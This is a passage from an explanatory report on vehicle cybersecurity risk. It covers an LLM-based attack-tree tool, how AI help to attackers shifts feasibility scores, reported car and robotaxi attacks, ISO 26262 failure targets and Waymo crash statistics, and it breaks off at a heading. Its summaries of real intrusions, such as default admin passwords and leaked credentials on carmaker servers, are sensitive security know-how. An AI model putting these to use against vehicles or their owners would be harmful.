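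The researchers used DefenseWeaver in security projects on four cars and attacked paths that it had rated medium or high. They report that these tests confirmed 11 paths, which the manufacturers or suppliers have since fixed. However, two of the 11 attacks only partly succeeded, because the testers connected to a chip's debug interface but the chip's protection kept them from reading its software. The tests also covered no paths that DefenseWeaver had rated low or very low, so they could not reveal an easy attack that it had wrongly rated as hard. That mistake is more dangerous than rating a hard attack as easy, because manufacturers are unlikely to look again at an attack rated as hard.

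The researchers also compared DefenseWeaver with seven experts from vehicle makers, suppliers and an assessment agency. Each expert drew attack trees for six systems, including a drone and a ship's navigation system. The experts then scored DefenseWeaver's trees and each other's from 1 to 4.

| Criterion | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Absence of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
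| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time per tree | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

DefenseWeaver's advantage in finding attacks looks real, because the experts sometimes included components that did not exist and overlooked a connection that only one of two similar cars had. But the advantage may partly come from the scoring criteria, which gave an attack tree full marks for detail only if it named specific techniques and examples. A language model can write these in seconds, while a busy engineer may leave them out.

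The comparison provides much less evidence about DefenseWeaver's feasibility ratings. The criterion of logical soundness included whether the ratings seemed reasonable, but the researchers did not compare DefenseWeaver's points with those the experts would have given. They also did not report how much the seven experts' ratings of the same systems differed, although such measurements of expert disagreement are rare.

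DefenseWeaver's scoring agent relies on a library of about 5,000 scores from expert reports, to which companies can add their own. It can therefore apply the experts' habits more uniformly than a group of people would, but it will also repeat any misunderstanding the experts share, such as a mistaken idea of the window of opportunity. The parts supplier UAES and the car maker Xiaomi have used the system commercially, and it has generated more than 8,200 attack trees. An error in the library could affect many of these trees in the same way, whereas individual analysts would make different errors.

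### When AI helps the attacker

Attackers can use language models too, which calls into question the points for time and expertise. These two factors can together contribute up to 27 of the 57 possible points.

The DefenseWeaver results give only limited evidence of the effect. The system cut the time to draft an attack tree from 36 minutes to less than one, but the lowest level on the time scale covers a whole day, so this saving alone would not change a score. Attackers could save far more time finding and exploiting a weakness, but human testers did that work on the four cars, and the researchers don't report how long it took. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

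The shuttle's mobile unit shows how much a score can depend on assumptions about the attacker. Its 28 points are based on several experts working for up to six months. If a proficient attacker with an AI assistant could do the same work in a month, the total would be 10 points (4 for time, 3 for expertise and 3 for knowledge). Feasibility would then be high, and the risk value would rise from 2 to 5. If the assistant replaced the experts but saved no time, the total would be 23 and the feasibility low.

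AI assistance affects other ratings less. An attack with a difficult window of opportunity and bespoke equipment scores 17 points for those two factors alone, so its rating stays at medium or below however much AI helps. AI also can't replace the attacker's physical access to the vehicle. Breier and Hou note that in electromagnetic attacks, attackers have to find the right position and timing again for each target.

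Engineers can check how much a rating depends on the attacker's effort by setting the time and expertise points to zero and adding up the rest. The mobile unit would then score 3. This exaggerates what AI can do today, but it identifies the attack paths rated below high only because of the time and expertise they require. Engineers can't do this check with CVSS or the attack-vector approach, which don't score time or expertise.

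Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, but it is harder to say when they should re-rate a particular attack on vehicles already in service. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou propose doing so when the vehicle's architecture or the kinds of attacker under consideration change, when the design gains a new secret key or security check, or when someone publishes an attack on a family of components that the vehicle uses.

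A more capable AI model could lower the scores of many attack paths at once without setting off any of these triggers, because the vehicle stays the same and nobody has published an attack on it. The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434, an obvious place for official guidance on this, is unlikely to appear before about 2029. Until then, manufacturers could treat the release of a much more capable model as a fourth trigger and start with the paths whose ratings depend mainly on time and expertise.

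## How often are vehicles attacked in practice?

Engineers who want to estimate *a*, the number of attempts a year, have to start from attacks that have already happened. Many are on record, but a researcher who takes over a borrowed car, a thief who steals one, a criminal who copies a carmaker's customer files and a man who throws eggs at a robotaxi want different things. Engineers can therefore infer almost nothing about how often one kind of attacker will act from how often another does.

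### Researchers' demonstrations

The best-known attack on a car is still the 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee. Two security researchers, Miller and Valasek, broke into its entertainment system remotely and, from there, reached the transmission, steering and brakes. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, this was the first fully remote attack shown to work with no changes to the car and no action by the driver. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

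In this case, one team attacked and the recall covered 1.4 million vehicles, but neither number is an attack frequency. The demonstration proved that a skilled team could succeed, which makes it good evidence about *p*. It is poor evidence about *a* because the attackers wanted the flaw fixed.

Researchers attacked a Tesla in 2016 and a Tesla Model 3 in 2023. In the 2023 attack, a team started from a Bluetooth connection and gained full control of the car's internal networks. The dates of such attacks depend on when skilled researchers choose to work on cars and publish, and these researchers tend to pick brands that will get attention.

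### Thefts

Thefts, by contrast, are numerous, but there is little technical detail about them. *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate* (Stumpf, 2024) describes the "Kia Boys", thieves who drew attention to some 5 million vehicles on the market without immobilisers, the devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key. The article is mainly about a more sophisticated attack that the Kia Boys did not need, in which a flaw in Kia's dealer system let an attacker unlock and start any Kia using its number plate. Kia fixed the flaw in about two months.

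A more recent weakness is in alarms and remote starters that dealers or owners add to a car. UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* reports critical flaws in three of the six systems examined and estimates that at least 2.2 million vehicles are vulnerable. According to UC San Diego, a thief could unlock the doors by Bluetooth instead of smashing a window, then start the car with locksmiths' tools. The estimate is again a count of exposed cars and doesn't show whether any thief has tried this.

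Theft statistics can't easily show how often vehicles are attacked electronically. Owners can report that a car was stolen, but a thief who unlocks it by radio leaves no broken glass to indicate how it was done.

### Company servers

In November 2026 the researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry described taking over customer accounts at two car brands, which they left unnamed at the carmakers' request (summarised in Mascellino 2026, *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*). Early that year they found that the brands' login servers still accepted the default password for an administration console. They changed the login details of a test account, signed in through the ordinary phone app, and unlocked and started the test car with its owner present. They wrote that they could have opened a session for any customer on those servers. Both carmakers fixed the flaw about two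 hours after learning of it.

Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes a separate route through one carmaker's Australian systems, which the pair explored in July. The route started from a number plate, which in Australia makes it fairly easy to find the vehicle's identification number. An internal tool, reachable from the internet, matched the identification number to a customer. Administrator credentials left in publicly readable code then helped them get into the login system. They spent two weeks studying that system and some days getting past its firewall.

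An attack potential rating would have been correct for this attack. Needing two to four weeks adds 4 points and needing an expert adds 6, while public knowledge, unlimited access and ordinary computers add nothing. The total of 10 means high feasibility. But ISO/SAE 21434 excludes company servers, so a team that kept strictly to its scope might never have rated the attack.

Researchers keep finding such flaws. *Hacking Subaru* describes one that Curry and Shah found in November 2024, which exposed Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, along with a year of each car's location history. In 2025 a researcher named Zveare used a dealer portal to transfer a friend's car to a new account and then unlock it. According to SecurityWeek, he believes this would have worked on any of that maker's models since 2012 with a standard connection unit.

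Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars* reports that the carmaker in Zveare's case found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw before him. Mascellino notes that neither write-up of the 2026 flaws mentions malicious use or whether the researchers checked for it.

Criminals attack these servers, but the NIS Cooperation Group finds that real incidents are mainly thefts or accidental losses of data. One of its examples is a 2023 Toyota notice about a possible leak caused by cloud settings, which required no attacker. The group also mentions several real attacks that disabled charging stations.

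### Robotaxis in the street

People who interfere with driverless vehicles often don't need a computer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, started offering rides in Denver in September 2026, and by late November police believed that one man had egged its cars at least 30 times. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the man blocks the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones, then throws eggs at them, sometimes without getting out of his car.

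Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that the man's car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for a rival ride service. That suggests a motive, though nobody has established one. The district attorney's office doubted that he had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. Waymo disagrees, since it has to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

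A San Francisco case from July 2025 caused more disruption with even less effort. Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk on a long dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at once and then didn't get in. Each paid a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025), so the whole attack cost about $250. Waymo then disabled rides in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) until the next morning (Fortune, 2026).

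This stunt scores 0 points for attack potential, the rating for the easiest attacks. A TARA could still easily miss it, because every booking was genuine and nobody altered any data. Limiting how many cars the booking software sends to one street would defend against it.

In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco with a passenger, Sherman Watson, in the front seat. They battered the car for about ten minutes and shattered the windscreen, while Watson could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Police classed the attack as "malicious mischief" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged one man with felony vandalism over four attacks on Waymos. Los Angeles police arrested another suspected Waymo vandal in July 2026 (MyNewsLA, 2026, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*).

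Robotaxis also block streets without any attack. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stopped in traffic lanes after San Francisco's fireworks and, according to the mayor, brought traffic to a standstill. A count of attacks based on blocked streets would have to exclude such incidents.

### Counts from incident collections

Several groups have compiled lists of vehicle security incidents, but they count different things.

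| Collection | What it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream, a security company | Publicly reported incidents from 2010 to November 2020 | 633 |
| Academic dataset (2024) | Vehicle security records, including software flaws | 908 |
| AutoSec-Timeline (December 2025) | Software flaws | 12,786 |
| AutoSec-Timeline (December 2025) | Security events with enough detail to use | 140 |

The Upstream figure comes from *A systematic mapping study on security countermeasures of in-vehicle communication systems* (2021). Of the 633 incidents recorded over eleven years, 207, almost a third, fell in 2020, although the data cover only part of that year. Attacks may have become more common, but journalists may also have reported more of them, or Upstream may have searched harder. The company sells monitoring to carmakers, and a post on its blog, *The New Front Lines* (Törnebrant, 2026), moves directly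 from the EU's warnings to the company's products. Upstream's data are useful for finding cases but are weak evidence of a trend.

The academic dataset has a different bias. *A dataset for cyber threat intelligence modeling of connected autonomous vehicles* (2024) combines Upstream's list with an academic attack database and the US government's register of software flaws. It covers only attacks directly on vehicles, so it leaves out ransomware, data leaks and other incidents on the servers of carmakers and rental companies. This excludes most known criminal activity.

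*GARAGE* (2026), a study of how well language models can draw attack graphs, takes its cases from AutoSec-Timeline. It started with 164 cases from blogs, reports, presentations and videos, and dropped 24 because the source had vanished or lacked technical detail, a filter that favours demonstrations.

Software flaws outnumber usable events by about 90 to 1, but their number largely reflects how hard people look for them. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers 2018 to 2024 and traces a spike in one year to reports about many chips from one maker, Qualcomm. Flaw counts are more useful for locating weaknesses than for estimating how often vehicles are attacked. More than a third of the flaws in connected-car software come from external apps, websites and cloud services (McRae, 2026, *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*).

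### The missing denominator

Even a perfect count would need a number to divide by. Stumpf puts Waymo's total at more than 270 million driverless miles, growing by 4 million a week, which is better information than most fleets offer. The 30 eggings in Denver could still produce very different rates:

| Miles counted | Eggings per million miles |
|---|---|
| All Waymo's driverless miles so far, 270 million | 0.11 |
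| All its miles in the ten weeks or so after the Denver launch, about 40 million | 0.75 |
| Only its miles in Denver, if these came to 1 million (an invented figure) | 30 |

The last is the most sensible choice for a Denver operator, but it reflects one man's behavior. If he stopped tomorrow, the rate could fall almost to zero without any change to the cars. Failure rates are expressed per hour, so converting from miles also requires assuming an average speed. At 15 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 18 million hours, and at 30 it is 9 million.

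For ordinary cars, the incident rate depends on which fleet size is used. The 2021 mapping study cites a forecast that the number of connected vehicles would grow from 330 million in 2018 to 775 million in 2023. Dividing Upstream's 207 incidents by the 2018 figure gives 0.63 incidents per million vehicles, and dividing by the 2023 figure gives 0.27. Neither rate means much, because one incident may affect a single car or every car a company has sold.

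It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Walz's prank could count as one attack, 50 false bookings or 50 affected vehicles. Shah and Curry's work could count as one demonstration, two vulnerable brands or an attack on every customer they could have reached. They tested only cars they owned or had permission to use, so a list that includes their work counts such tests as attacks.

Many events are listed late or never. Walz's prank became public after three months, and Watson's ordeal after two. If prosecutors decide that egging a car is not a crime, such incidents may not appear in crime figures either. Manufacturers report new attacks to the approval authority, but Regulation 155 doesn't require the authority to publish what it learns. An operator can estimate rates better because it knows its own mileage and its vehicles carry cameras. Waymo could probably calculate a good rate for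 vandalism, but it declined to give Watson the video of his own case.

The hardest problem is that the number of attacks per vehicle may depend on the size of the fleet, which would make last year's rate a poor guide to next year's as a fleet grows. Doubling the number of identical receivers should roughly double the number of failures, but doubling the number of robotaxis may more than double the number of attacks, because a ransom demand against a larger fleet is worth more and more people have a reason to resent it. The Denver eggings began in the same month as the service. Attacks per vehicle could also fall as a fleet grows, if a city has only a few vandals or people get used to the cars.

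### Has a remote takeover injured anyone?

There appears to be no published case of a malicious attacker taking remote control of a moving road vehicle and injuring someone. The NIS Cooperation Group's assessment is the best evidence for this, because the group reviewed related incidents for each of its 14 top risks. Its examples of people taking over a vehicle's controls are all researchers' demonstrations. The closest real event was when a tractor maker remotely disabled machines that had been stolen from Ukraine.

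This evidence is stronger for large attacks than for small ones. An attack that steered a hundred cars off the road in an afternoon would be very hard to hide, but an investigator with no reason to suspect an intruder may blame a single crash on the driver.

The street attacks have come closer to hurting people. Watson was inside the car while the glass broke. After a crowd set another robotaxi on fire, Waymo said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the car carried no riders and that nobody had reported an injury. In both cases the attackers were standing next to the vehicle.

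### Recorded and predicted attackers

The attackers who appear in these records only partly match the ones that the frameworks put first.

| Attacker | In the published record | In the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Most takeovers of steering, brakes or door locks | Top of the 2017 connected-car ranking, as "sensationalist" |
| Thief or fraudster | Thefts of cars and data, often with no known method | EVITA expected money to be behind most attacks |
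| Vandal or prankster | Repeated attacks on robotaxis | Listed, but often as somebody who works through a computer |
| State | No published attack on a road vehicle's controls | Behind three of the EU's 14 top risks |

EVITA's prediction has been most accurate for real crime. The 2017 ranking by Karahasanovic and colleagues inevitably matches the published demonstrations, but Walz is a better example of an attention-seeker than Miller and Valasek. He wanted an audience, and he used 50 volunteers and a phone app to stop a robotaxi service in part of a city, without the extra skill that the ranking attributes to sensationalists.

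Chakraborty and Chen correctly expected cheap and convenient attacks at the roadside, but all the types they scored aim to deceive the vehicle's perception. The Denver man did not need to deceive it, because a driverless car stops when it sees a cone in front of it.

The record of attacks can neither support nor refute the EU experts' assessment of states. A government that had planted a hidden function in a fleet would have good reason to leave it unused until a crisis, so we would expect years without an incident whether or not the function exists.

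## How are conventional safety failure rates set and measured?

Safety engineers have failure rates to work with, but the target of one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours covers only one kind of failure. They derive it without estimating how often the vehicle will crash.

### From a hazard to an ASIL

The procedure is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, which Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers describe a function, such as the hospital shuttle's steering, and list the ways it could malfunction. They then pair each malfunction with a driving situation in which it could hurt somebody. For example, the shuttle could steer right without a command while passing people on the pavement. The HARA considers only injury to people, not property damage.

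Each pair of hazard and driving situation gets three grades. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in that situation. Severity, from S0 to S3, runs from no injuries to fatal ones. Controllability runs from C0, where an average driver can generally avert the harm, to C3, where that is difficult or impossible. The sum of the three digits gives the ASIL, with 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

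| The shuttle steers without a command | E | S | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a busy pavement, with a driver at the wheel | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Beside a busy pavement, with no driver | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | D |
| On a detour it takes a few times a year, with no driver | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | B |

These example grades are judgements, as in a real HARA, although the German car industry association publishes tables of typical exposures. The steering has to meet level D, the strictest in the list.

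Without a driver, controllability is generally rated C3. For example, in a HARA for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a government research centre identified five hazards of automated lane centring, the function that keeps a car in its lane. These ranged from ASIL B to D at levels 1 and 2 with an attentive driver, but all five were ASIL D at levels 3 to 5.

Engineers assume that the steering computer has malfunctioned, judge how bad that would be, and use that judgment to decide how rare the maker has to make such malfunctions. None of the three grades covers how often the computer malfunctions.

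### Targets for broken hardware

For random hardware failures, such as a transistor burning out, each ASIL corresponds to a target failure rate, measured in failures in time (FIT). One FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The targets cover only failures that violate a safety goal, such as "the shuttle must not steer without a command".

| ASIL | Target rate per hour | In FIT | Expected failures in a million vehicles over 9,500 hours each |
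|---|---|---|---|
| D | Under 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 95 |
| C | Under 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 950 |
| B | Under 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 950 |
| A | None | – | – |

In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* gives 9,500 hours as a typical estimate of a car's useful life. A robotaxi on the road for 20 hours a day would reach that in about 16 months.

Proving a rate of 10 FIT by testing would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years with 10,000 devices running continuously. Engineers therefore usually calculate the rate from the base rates of individual components, which they look up in a handbook or reliability standard. One such standard is Siemens SN 29500, which the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) describes along with its alternatives. Engineers then combine the component rates in a fault tree, a diagram showing which failures lead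 to the dangerous one.

The magazine *In Compliance* describes a warning indicator that fails if a resistor breaks the circuit, a capacitor short-circuits, or both lamps burn out. Suppose the resistor has a rate of 1 FIT, the capacitor 2 FIT and each lamp 1,000 FIT (all invented figures). Either the resistor or the capacitor can cause the failure on its own, so their rates add up to 3 FIT.

The chance that one lamp burns out within 9,500 hours is 9,500 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0095. If the lamps fail independently, the chance that both burn out in that time is 0.0095², or about 0.00009. Averaged over the 9,500 hours, that is 9.5 FIT, just under the ASIL D limit, although each lamp's own failure rate is a hundred times too high. The other parts bring the total to 12.5 FIT, slightly above the limit. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the 2018 edition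 of ISO 26262 uses this kind of lifetime average.

If the vehicle tests its lamps every ten hours and a mechanic immediately replaces any that have failed, the pair's failure rate falls to 0.01 FIT, because both lamps would have to fail within the same ten hours. This is why the standard also limits hidden faults. According to Texas Instruments, an ASIL D design must cover at least 90 percent of the faults that could otherwise go unnoticed until a second fault occurs.

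A shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of having two lamps. If one lamp failure in a hundred comes from a voltage surge that destroys both lamps, the surge alone contributes 10 FIT, however often the vehicle runs its test.

The calculation also assumes that a part's failure rate stays constant. *SISSA* (2024), a study of fault and intrusion monitoring inside vehicles, contrasts this with the "bathtub curve", on which parts fail more often when they are new and again when they wear out. A figure of 10 FIT is therefore an estimate calculated from handbook data and an independence assumption. It is still much better grounded than a guess, because the handbooks are based on real failures of similar parts.

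### Software has no failure rate

A programming error is already in the code when the vehicle leaves the factory, and it produces the same wrong behavior every time the same conditions arise. Because such errors don't occur at random, safety standards set no probability targets for software, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes.

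For software, ISO 26262 lists methods instead of setting failure rates, and marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each ASIL. In an example from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), graceful degradation (shutting down less important functions first) is the only highly recommended error-handling mechanism at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. Schildbach is sceptical of redundancy in software, because separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes.

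The one exception is a component that has already proved itself in use, which new driving software has not. A company can skip the prescribed process for such a component, but it then has to stay within a maximum incident rate. For ASIL D, Schildbach gives a limit of one incident in a billion hours.

The 10 FIT target leaves out design errors, although these also cause dangerous failures. A shuttle whose steering hardware meets the target could still have a software bug that causes failures far more often, and no figure in the HARA or the hardware analysis would reveal it. For most of a vehicle's automated functions, the manufacturer's evidence of safety is that its engineers followed a demanding process. The usual contrast between exact safety numbers and vague security grades is therefore much weaker than it seems.

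### Harm without a fault

A vehicle can also hurt people when nothing in it has broken and the software does what its designers specified. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated vehicle following a lorry that has sheets of ice on top. The vehicle may not drop back because its sensors can't detect the load properly, and the ice then falls on it. Or it may detect the falling ice and swerve, as specified, into the next lane.

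ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers ask two yes-or-no questions: whether an event could cause harm and whether people can generally control it. They don't consider exposure or assign an ASIL. Putze and colleagues call this a step back from ISO 26262 and find that none of ISO 21448's central clauses requires a maker to quantify a risk.

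The standard encourages numerical criteria and suggests several principles for choosing them. A maker can reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, match the safety of a comparable existing system, add no more than a tiny amount to people's natural risk of death, or show that the system prevents more harm than it causes.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for nothing may cause a rear-end collision, so it shouldn't do this more often than human drivers cause such collisions. Suppose drivers in some country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 120,000 rear-end collisions, which is one in 5 million kilometres. The distance the maker has to drive without a single false braking is

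τ = −ln(α) / A

Here *A* is the acceptable rate, and α is the risk that a system worse than the target passes by luck. With α at 5 percent, −ln(α) is about 3, and the test takes 15 million kilometres. If the car brakes falsely once, it fails the test. The maker can't simply drive further, because repeated chances would let more systems worse than the target pass.

If another vehicle is close behind in one false braking out of five, and its driver fails to stop in half of those cases, only one false braking in ten causes a collision. The acceptable rate of false braking is then ten times higher, and 1.5 million kilometres of driving are enough to verify it.

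Putze and colleagues object that several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same harm, so the risks from those behaviours must be added together. The probabilities also depend on the vehicle. For example, a vehicle that uses motorways more often will spend more time behind lorries, so a figure from another model may not apply to it.

For automated driving, the same reasoning produces test distances that no company could drive. The draft technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests that level 3 systems need about as much road testing as today's level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening the tests and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

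### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this kind of reasoning to deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, it would have to drive

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

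without a death. The result depends on the human rate, which has moved between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, 214 million miles would do.

At an average of 30 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 330 FIT, far above the 10 FIT allowed for one ASIL D safety goal. But a vehicle has many safety goals, and thirty at that limit would total 300 FIT, though not every violation would kill somebody. Schildbach nevertheless considers the ISO 26262 rates too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but adds that real systems generally do far better than their targets.

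One fleet, Waymo's, has now covered the distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At about four million miles a week, it passed 275 million in early July and would have reached roughly 360 million by early December.

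Waymo has not met the condition of no deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August another car hit a man in Dallas and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Kalra and Paddock's question covers deaths regardless of blame, so this one counts. A test designed to allow one death would need about 435 million miles.

Even a record with no deaths would leave some doubt about a fleet's safety. Schildbach points out that, strictly, the system may not change during such a test, but Waymo's total mileage covers many software versions. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths and doesn't publish a separate fatality rate.

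### Measured crash rates

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. These figures from Waymo cover its 271.3 million miles in five areas and count every crash in which its car made contact, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
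| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The rate in the last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the Waymo rate is uncertain, and one more crash would raise it by about a third.

The human crash rate is also an estimate. Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the same areas, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. The resulting human rate of injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet can look better or worse depending on which city is used for comparison.

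Injuries fell least in front-to-rear crashes, by 48 percent. Crashes caused by false braking would be in this group, but the published totals don't show which car hit the other.

Waymo has put its methods through peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's studies found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles and large reductions again over 56.7 million. Insurance claims partly avoid the problem of unreported crashes. A study over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

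The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA for 2021 to 2024. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, researchers found that only 22 percent were ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower.

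IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and the others don't disclose theirs. Waymo's record can't be used to estimate the others'. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, a freely available level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average human driver.

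## Can the likelihood of attack be compared with a failure rate?

Suppose a manufacturer can fund only one of two projects. One would halve the failure rate of its steering hardware. The other would give every vehicle its own secret key, so that an attacker who extracts a key can compromise only that vehicle instead of the whole fleet. The engineers have a calculated failure rate per hour for the steering and an attack feasibility rating of "very low" for the key. Choosing between the projects requires them to weigh the two risks against each other, even without a common unit.

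### One fleet, two risks

A common unit for attacks and failures could be the expected number per year across a fleet. A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 automated vehicles, each driven 2,000 hours a year, would total 200 million driving hours a year. If its steering hardware failed dangerously at the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the manufacturer would expect two such failures a year.

Suppose also that attackers carry out one fleet-wide attack every ten years and endanger 1,000 vehicles each time. That averages 100 vehicles a year, which divided by 200 million hours is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, fifty times the hardware rate. The two rates would be equal only if such an attack happened once in 500 years, because it would then endanger an average of 2 vehicles a year, the same as hardware failures.

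The same sum works for other fleets. If an attack endangers a share *f* of the vehicles, each vehicle drives *h* hours a year and the hardware fails at the rate λ, the risks match at one attack every *T* years, where

T = f / (h × λ)

Here that is 0.01 / (2,000 × 10⁻⁸) = 500. The result does not depend on the size of the fleet, as long as an attack on a larger fleet endangers proportionately more vehicles, but it depends heavily on the other assumptions.

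| Assumption changed | Dangerous hardware failures a year | The risks match at one attack every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 500 years |
| The attack endangers 10 vehicles | 2 | 5 years |
| The attack endangers all 100,000 vehicles | 2 | 50,000 years |
| Each vehicle drives 20 hours a day | 7.3 | 137 years |
| The hardware is ten times better than its target | 0.2 | 5,000 years |
| The vehicle has thirty safety goals, all at the limit | 60 | 17 years |

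The number of vehicles an attack reaches has the largest effect. If separate keys cut that number from 1,000 to 10, an attack every five years would be no worse than the hardware failures.

The match also assumes that a vehicle under attack does as much harm as one with broken steering. An attack could do more harm, because the attacker can choose a motorway at rush hour, whereas a chip may fail at a red light. It could also do less, because many of the 1,000 vehicles might stop. If an attacked vehicle were a tenth as likely to hurt anyone, the interval would shrink from 500 years to 50.

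The hardware target is a narrow basis for comparison because it leaves out software errors. The American death rate for human drivers, roughly 330 per billion hours, is broader. At that rate, people driving the fleet's 200 million hours would cause about 65 deaths a year. An attack that killed one person in each of 1,000 vehicles would cause as many deaths on average if it happened once every 15 years.

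An average also doesn't show whether harm is spread over time or happens all at once. Two failures a year are two separate accidents, whereas the attack could fill a city's hospitals in one afternoon. A manufacturer or a government may reasonably want to spend more on preventing the attack, but that is a judgement about what people find tolerable, and they have to make it separately from calculating the average.

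This arithmetic is easy, but the frequency of attack is made up. Most of the arguments against comparing it with a failure rate are reasons to think that nobody can estimate it better.

### Grades that look like numbers

The feasibility grades in a TARA only give an order and do not show how far apart they are. An engineer therefore cannot get the frequency from them by reading "very low" as some small probability.

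Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, shows what goes wrong when people calculate with such grades. A draft of IEC 62443-3-2, a security standard for industrial control systems, included an example that graded likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them. The drafters called a product of 4 tolerable, without giving a reason, and divided every product by 4 to get a "risk reduction factor". Braband argues that if the grades were letters, nobody could work out B times C or explain why the letters should be multiplied rather than added.

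Multiplying likelihood and impact grades can give badly misleading scores. If each grade stands for ten times as much as the one below it, a certain event (5) with a trivial impact (1) scores 5, while a possible event (3) with a minor impact (2) scores 6 but carries only a tenth of the risk. In a typical example, Braband found that scenarios with the same score could differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand. He calls the practice "pseudo-quantification". The draft failed its vote, but ETSI's method for vehicle radio links, TVRA, multiplies grades in the same way.

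A manufacturer could solve part of this problem by testing. If its testers broke into 18 of 20 sample parts rated high and 1 of 20 rated low, it could use the results to estimate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for each rating. It would still have no value for *a*, the number of attempts a year.

### Chance and intent

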